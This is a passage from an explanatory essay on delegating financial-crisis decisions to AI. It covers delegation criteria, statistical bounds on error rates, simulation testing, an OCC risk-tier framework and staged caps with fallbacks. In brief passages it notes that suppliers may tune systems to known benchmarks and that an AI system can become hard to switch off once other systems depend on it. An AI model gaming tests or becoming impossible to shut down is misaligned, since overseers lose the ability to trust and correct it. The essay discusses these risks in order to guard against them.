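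A workable statute could delegate a narrower power. It might let a central bank's system lend up to a fixed daily amount against listed bonds, with haircuts set in advance. The governor would answer for every loan, and any two board members could stop the system at once. The central bank would keep each version of the system and its inputs so that a court or auditor could rerun a disputed case. A bank that was refused a loan could appeal to a person within hours and, if it won, claim compensation from the central bank. Parliament would have to renew the power every few years.

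The statute would also have to cover updates. A new version of a model may treat the same bank differently, so installing it can amount to changing the rule. US law requires a two-thirds majority on each of two boards before anyone can set the least-cost test aside even once. It would be strange if a software supplier could change when a system lends, or to whom, through a routine update without a vote.

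## Tests for deciding what to delegate

Before letting software make some crisis decisions, a legislature would have to decide which ones. Danielsson and Uthemann have proposed six criteria for choosing them, and an American bank regulator uses similar criteria to review AI at banks. Neither set includes a minimum accuracy. The accuracy needed depends on how much harm delays and mistakes would cause, how well people would do the same job, and how many cases there are to test the system on.

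### Six criteria

The six criteria are questions about a task that a financial authority might give to AI:

- Data: are there enough past cases to learn from, or does the outcome depend on things the data leave out?
- Changeability of the rules: are the rules fixed, or does the authority rewrite them as events unfold?
- Objectives: can someone tell the system clearly what to achieve, and check whether it does?
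- Authority: could one official make the decision, or does it take a committee or several institutions?
- Responsibility: if something goes wrong, is it clear which people are responsible?
- Consequences: would a mistake be small, large but manageable, or catastrophic?

Danielsson and Uthemann rate seven groups of tasks. These four show the range:

| | Fraud checks and compliance | Small-bank resolution | Large-bank resolution | Global crisis |
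| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Ample | Limited | Rare | Very rare or none |
| Changeability of rules | Very low | Partial | Full | Full |
| Objectives | Clear | Clear | Complex | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority | Single | Mostly single | Multiple | Multiple and international |
| Responsibility | Mostly clear | Mostly clear | Often unclear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | Small | Moderate | Severe | Very severe |

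The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and rest on a distinction between microprudential regulation, which covers day-to-day matters such as risk management and fraud, and macroprudential regulation, which tries to prevent and contain system-wide crises. In day-to-day work, data are plentiful, the rules hardly change between decisions, and mistakes do little damage, whereas the opposite is true in a crisis.

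The criteria have no weights or pass mark. VoxEU's *artificial intelligence and financial stability* phrases them as yes-or-no questions, but an authority would still have to decide what to do with a task that gets four good answers and two bad ones. This matters little for most tasks in the table, because nearly all the ratings worsen together from left to right, but small-bank resolution has mixed ratings.

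Some ratings also depend on the country. The objective in a small-bank failure is clear in the United States, where Congress wrote the least-cost test, but less clear in Europe, where the law lists several objectives. The authority rating describes who decides now, and a legislature could change that. The "small" rating for the consequences of fraud checks is only an average. Most missed frauds cost little, but the FDIC expected to lose about $52 million on the two banks that failed in 2025, and it suspected fraud at both.

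The task categories are also broad. When a large bank fails, somebody has to calculate insured balances, value loans and decide whether taxpayers should bear losses. Calculating insured balances follows fixed rules and has plenty of data to work from, however large the bank is. The criteria are therefore more useful for single steps than for whole events.

### Speed, reversibility and the human alternative

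The six criteria do not include speed. Danielsson and Uthemann give severe market turmoil the same ratings as a large-bank failure, so an authority that followed the table would not let AI handle it. Yet the automatic lending facilities they proposed in 2025 are meant for such turmoil. The two positions are compatible if the facility counts as a separate task. Lending for a week against government bonds has fixed rules and a clear objective, and a cap limits the damage from a mistake.

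The criteria also leave out reversibility, which is separate from the size of the consequences. When a central bank lends $1 billion for a week against bonds, far more money is involved than in closing a bank with $60 million of assets. But the central bank will normally get its money back or keep the bonds, while nobody can restore the closed bank to what it was.

Sisodia's "Decision Delegation Matrix" includes reversibility and adds another test, whether someone can verify the answer independently. If a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, people keep the decision, though AI can prepare the action for a person to sign if independent checks are strong. If a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, AI can act within limits when checks are strong, but staff review its output before using it when checks are weak. Sisodia synthesized the matrix from other people's research and has not tested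 it.

Finally, the table does not rate how well people do the same tasks, and a poor rating is a reason to keep a task with people only if they would do it better. Scarce data count against AI, but most officials have also seen few crises. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that both people and AI make more mistakes when events are infrequent. In their 2025 paper, they conclude that AI will have no intrinsic advantage over human supervisors in preventing crises, which is a weaker claim than saying it would do worse.

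### Weighing delay against mistakes

A simple comparison brings in two of the missing factors. Suppose officials take 10 hours to reach a decision, each hour of delay costs 1 (say, $1 million), and they are wrong 10 percent of the time. An AI system decides at once and is wrong 15 percent of the time. If a mistake costs L, the average cost of a decision is

- people: 10 + 0.10L
- AI: 0.15L

AI is cheaper when 0.05L is less than 10, which means when L is below 200.

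| Cost of a mistake | Average cost with people | Average cost with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 150 |

The threshold rises with the cost of delay. If a bank run makes each hour of delay cost 20, AI is cheaper for any mistake costing less than 4,000. If a bank is declining slowly and officials have weeks to decide, delay costs almost nothing, so AI is worth using only if it makes fewer mistakes than people.

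The case for the faster decision-maker is stronger when mistakes can be undone. If later checks catch two thirds of all mistakes, whoever made them, and undoing a mistake costs a tenth of L, then the average mistake costs 0.4L instead of L. The threshold rises from 200 to 500.

The comparison assumes that an AI system's mistakes do as much damage as a person's. They may do more because they can all happen together. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that if an authority uses one AI engine for many supervisory tasks, the engine's mistakes become systemic. A hundred examiners who are each wrong in a tenth of their cases will mostly be wrong about different things, but a single system that misinterprets a rule will misapply it everywhere. Even if the average loss is the same, a deposit insurer with a limited fund can cope better with steady small losses than with a single huge one.

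If the AI system is wrong only 8 percent of the time, it is faster and more accurate, so it is the better choice however serious a mistake would be. The decision to delegate then depends on whether anyone can know that its error rate is really 8 percent.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has handled n cases without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, and the cases are independent and similar, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

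(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n, but for small n that approximation is too high. With five cases, it gives 60 percent, while the exact formula gives 45 percent.

| Cases without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A deposit insurer could collect 3,000 payout calculations in a single test. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, so it would need about 215 years to collect five. Small-bank failures fall in between. To show that a system is wrong less often than the officials in the example, an authority would need 29 bank failures in which the system made no mistake. At the recent American rate of two failures a year, that would take more than 14 years.

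A single mistake raises the upper bound on the error rate by many more percentage points when the record is short. With five cases, the bound rises from 45 to 66 percent, compared with a rise from 0.1 to 0.16 percent with 3,000 cases.

Real cases are often less independent than the formula assumes. Three thousand accounts at one bank, for example, share the same records and program. If only 20 of them are trust accounts, which have their own insurance rules, a clean record on those 20 supports an upper bound of 14 percent on the error rate for trusts. Even that bound doesn't apply to trusts at a bank that keeps its records differently.

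Someone also has to be able to recognise a mistake. A reviewer can determine from the law and the account records whether a payout was correct, but no one could confirm that a system had got five rescues right.

The same arithmetic applies to people. No authority can show that its officials make the right choice in 90 percent of rescues, so opponents of delegation cannot appeal to a proven human record. But officials make different mistakes from one another, and voters or ministers can remove them. Those are good reasons to keep people in charge when nobody knows whether people or AI would decide better.

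### Whether simulated crises can fill the gap

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing public authorities' AI on benchmark tasks and tabletop exercises, in which the system would recommend or decide how to respond to hypothetical crises. A central bank could run 3,000 simulated crises in far less time than a real one lasts.

A clean record in such tests limits the plausible error rate inside the simulator. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the next real crisis will be unlike anything the designers included, and nobody knows how the system would perform in it. After 3,000 perfect simulations, the highest plausible error rate is still about 20 percent:

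0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 20%.

Running more simulations of the same kind would not reduce it, so the designers would have to imagine a wider range of crises. The 3,000 runs may also be 100 variations on each of 30 scenarios. If the system tends to get all the variations of a scenario right or all of them wrong, the runs provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent cases, and the bound is nearly 10 percent even inside the simulator.

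A simulator must also predict how banks and depositors will respond to what the authority does. Danielsson and Uthemann think a model can learn such responses if its training data include policy changes of the same kind. Central banks have changed interest rates many hundreds of times, so the data on rate changes are fairly good. They have much less experience with emergency loans that start automatically, so predicting the response to those loans would involve more guesswork.

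The answers are also hard to mark. If eight of ten experienced officials would close a simulated bank and the system rescues it, the system may be wrong or may have noticed something they missed. The test measures agreement with experts, which is useful to know but different from accuracy.

Simulations are much better at exposing faults. If a system lends more than its cap, stops working when a data feed fails or changes its recommendation when only the bank's name changes, it has failed, even if the simulator represents depositors badly. A few such failures are enough to reject a system, but thousands of passes cannot show that it is ready for a rescue. Danielsson and Uthemann expect private firms to optimise their systems for known benchmarks, and they recommend some deliberate vagueness in the design. The scenarios should therefore stay secret from suppliers.

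### An American regulator's four tiers

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. The title uses the term that federal agencies adopted for AI after an executive order. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

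The OCC framework's main principle is that controls should depend on the harm a system could do, not on how advanced it is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes an example: a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may weigh: the consequences of the decision, its reversibility, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, whether someone can explain the output, and where the system came from.

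The framework illustrates four tiers of risk, reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026):

| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own, with a high impact that is hard to reverse | Payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts while a person monitors it, or gives advice that carries great weight | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
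| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve and can reverse | Document summaries for credit memos, research |
| 4, low | Handles no customer or financial data and takes no direct action | General staff questions, coding help |

The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier. It distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and must have a practical chance to step in. The second arrangement is close to letting the system act unless someone vetoes it.

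The tiers give an odd result when applied to a deposit insurer. A program that pays insured depositors without approval would probably belong in tier 1, even though it is among the easiest systems to test. A model that helps write a memo recommending a rescue could land in tier 3 if an official has to approve the memo, or in tier 2 if its advice carries great weight. The tiers are a reasonable guide to how closely to control a system but a poor guide to whether an authority should use it, because none of the seven factors measures how often the system or people make mistakes.

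According to Crowell & Moring, the framework also creates no new legal requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Since 2 November 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners have been able to issue a formal finding, called a matter requiring attention, only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. A bank therefore cannot receive one merely for departing from the framework.

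The framework covers banks' use of AI in what the OCC (2026) calls "normal-course business activities", such as lending, payments and fraud detection. It applies to national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). It does not cover the OCC's, the FDIC's or the Fed's own use of AI, so no authority has to consult it before using AI to help close a bank.

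The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), American guidance issued jointly with the Fed and the FDIC in April 2026, excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. It therefore covers a bank's statistical model for predicting loan losses, but not a chatbot or a simple payment formula. The guidance is not enforceable. Leaving out fixed rules is sensible for guidance about statistical models, but an authority should test its own formulas as carefully as its AI, since the harm in Robodebt came from simple averaging.

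The November framework does cover a problem that affects any test result. Steptoe notes that validating a system once may not be enough, because updates, new prompts or supplier changes can alter its behaviour. An authority that counts clean cases would have to restart its count after any change that could affect the answers, or at least rerun its old cases on the new version.

### Widening a delegation in stages

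An authority that cannot prove an AI system's error rate is low can still limit the harm a mistake does. In the example of officials who need 10 hours and are wrong 10 percent of the time, the authority can cautiously assume that the AI system's error rate is p, the highest rate plausible given its record. AI is still the better choice if the harm from a mistake is equivalent to less than 10 ÷ (p − 0.10) hours of the officials' work.

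| Cases without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate | Largest acceptable mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 11 |
| 5 | 45% | 29 |
| 10 | 26% | 63 |
| 20 | 14% | 256 |
| 29 | 9.8% | No limit |

The authority could start with a small cap and raise it as the record grows. The last row holds only if later cases resemble the earlier ones. A $10 billion loan can go wrong in ways that a $10 million loan cannot, for example by moving the price of its own collateral. It would be safer to raise the cap gradually and treat each large increase as partly a new task.

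Before the first stage, the authority could run the system in parallel with its staff, recording what the system would have done while only the staff's decisions take effect. This would provide more cases for evaluating the system without adding risk, and the extra cost would be small because the authority already pays its staff to make these decisions.

Danielsson and Uthemann compare the spread of AI from routine to harder work with the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. A simple safeguard is to treat a clean record as evidence only about the task that produced it. For example, correctly calculating a million insured balances doesn't show that a system can value a half-built hotel.

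Delegated power can also be difficult to take back. Danielsson argues that an authority cannot simply switch off an AI system once other systems depend on it, because the shutdown might cause more disruption than the fault. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC's framework suggests that banks limit what an agent can access and how fast it can act, and test a fallback process. The fallback has to work both when the system stops and when it keeps running but gives wrong answers. The following examples use illustrative figures to show how an authority could apply these ideas to four tasks from the earlier sections.

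### Calculating and paying insured deposits

A deposit insurer can let software act alone in clear cases because the rules are fixed, the answers can be checked, and delay leaves people without money for rent or food. In the EU, a law may have to authorise the automated decision.

The insurer could limit the program to account types with at least 3,000 clean test cases. It could also release payments in stages. Suppose a fault makes the program overpay 1 percent of customers by $5,000 each. If the insurer pays 100,000 customers at once, the error costs $5 million. If it pays 1,000 and then pauses, the error costs about $50,000. Staff who check 300 of those accounts have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one overpayment. They need to look for overpayments deliberately because customers may not report them, though they will complain if they are underpaid.

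As a fallback, the insurer could advance every identified customer up to $5,000, but never more than it certainly owes them, while staff calculate the rest with older software.

Joint accounts, trusts and accounts held through payment apps should each qualify on their own test record. Two mistakes with the same cause would be a good reason to suspend the program for that type of account, since they suggest a fault that affects many other accounts. The insurer should also suspend the program when the insurance rules change, until it has tested the program again.

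### Resolving a small bank

When a small bank is failing, the system should recommend how to resolve it and leave the decision to people. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could help find the least-cost resolution by evaluating the alternatives. But officials can usually prepare the closure of a small bank for weeks, so a faster answer adds little. To be worth using, the system has to be more accurate than the staff or make them more accurate.

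An authority could start with banks that have less than $1 billion in assets and no sign of fraud. It could let the system name a preferred bid only if that bid stays cheapest when the assets are worth 5 percent more or less than estimated. In the earlier worked example, a different bid became cheapest when the asset value rose by about 1.5 percent. In that case, the system would show the costs without recommending a bid, and officials would know that the valuation needed more work.

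If the system fails, staff can compare the bids as they do now. If they run out of time, the guarantor can move the accounts to a temporary bank, as the FDIC did with SVB, and choose a buyer later. This fallback can be expensive, but it avoids a hurried, irreversible sale.

Each failed bank has hundreds or thousands of loans, so testing the system on individual loans would provide evidence without waiting 14 years for enough banks to fail. If the system estimated the values of several hundred past loans from different banks and years more accurately than the guarantor's own valuers, it could provide the official estimate for small loans. Later, if one bid was cheapest by a wide margin, the FDIC's board might adopt the system's comparison of the bids without a full staff review.

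The guarantor should look at the direction of the errors as well as their average size. If the system values half the loans 5 percent too high and half 5 percent too low, the errors roughly cancel out, but if it values them all 5 percent too high, the guarantor may choose the wrong bid. Errors that mostly go one way would justify no longer using the system to value loans, even if each error was small.

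### Running a capped liquidity facility

A central bank can let software lend on its own if the bank fixes the terms and the maximum amount in advance. The software should follow a written rule, at least at first, because the task doesn't require a system that learns.

Suppose the facility lends up to $20 billion a day for one week against government bonds, with a 3 percent haircut, so that a borrower gets $97 for bonds worth $100. The central bank could also cap each borrower at $1 billion. If every borrower from one day's lending defaulted and the bonds fell by 10 percent, the central bank would hold bonds worth $90 for each $97 it had lent, a loss of about $1.4 billion. Its board can decide beforehand whether the bank could bear that loss, without knowing how often the software will make a mistake.

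Danielsson sees another advantage in a published trigger. If trading programs can factor in that the central bank will step in when prices fall by a certain amount, they gain nothing by coordinating on strategies that make money only if prices fall further.

As a fallback, staff would lend on the same published terms. A stop button that closed the facility during a panic could start the run the facility was meant to prevent, so the button should pass new requests to staff and leave existing loans in place. The staff would need their own lending cap and enough people on duty to handle the requests.

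The central bank could use test loans on calm days to build a record of how the facility performs. If 300 banks each borrowed $1 million twice a year, the record would gain 600 cases a year of checking collateral, paying out and collecting repayment. The tests would also reveal banks that had not put collateral in place, which was SVB's problem. They would not show how borrowers behave in a panic, so a large increase in the cap should wait until the facility has operated through a real period of stress. The board might then let a model set the haircut within a published range, such as 2 to 5 percent.

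The central bank should suspend the facility or change its terms if prices repeatedly fall just far enough to open it and then recover, or if banks borrow only to earn a higher rate on the cash elsewhere. If a data feed fails or gives impossible prices, the software should hand control to staff at once.

### Rescuing a systemic bank

Costly delay favours AI in a large rescue, but the choice also depends on AI's error rate, which nobody knows. Suppose each hour of delay costs $1 billion and a wrong decision costs $100 billion. With the error rates from the first comparison, 15 percent for AI and 10 percent for people, AI would be the better choice because a wrong decision costs less than the $200 billion threshold. But even after five crises without a mistake, AI's error rate could plausibly be 45 percent. The threshold would then be $29 billion, and people would be the better choice if their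 own error rate really is 10 percent.

A central bank can automate some lending to give ministers time to decide about the bank. If the capped facility slows the run enough to reduce the cost of delay to $0.1 billion an hour, the threshold falls to $20 billion even if AI is wrong only 15 percent of the time. Ten hours of human discussion then costs $1 billion, while lowering the chance of a $100 billion mistake by 5 percentage points is worth $5 billion.

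The system should only inform the rescue decision. It could estimate withdrawals, value collateral and show how the ranking of options changes with the weights ministers choose. It should have no access to payment systems, and the authority should compare the system's figures with those of a second system from another supplier. The fallback is a small team that can produce its own rough figures from payment data and a few of the largest loans.

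Some of this work can be checked quickly. By Tuesday, officials can compare Monday's forecast of withdrawals with what customers withdrew. If the forecasts prove accurate across several banks and episodes, the authority could use them directly to decide how much cash to have ready. If the first day's forecast is badly wrong, officials should stop using the model for the rest of that crisis, since it is probably missing whatever makes this run different.

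No amount of testing available today would justify letting an AI system do more than advise on the rescue itself. Real crises are too few, experts disagree about simulated ones, and no one can measure an error rate for the choice of who should bear the losses. The law also reserves the decision for particular people. A legislature could change that, but it would be giving the system a power that nobody had been able to test.
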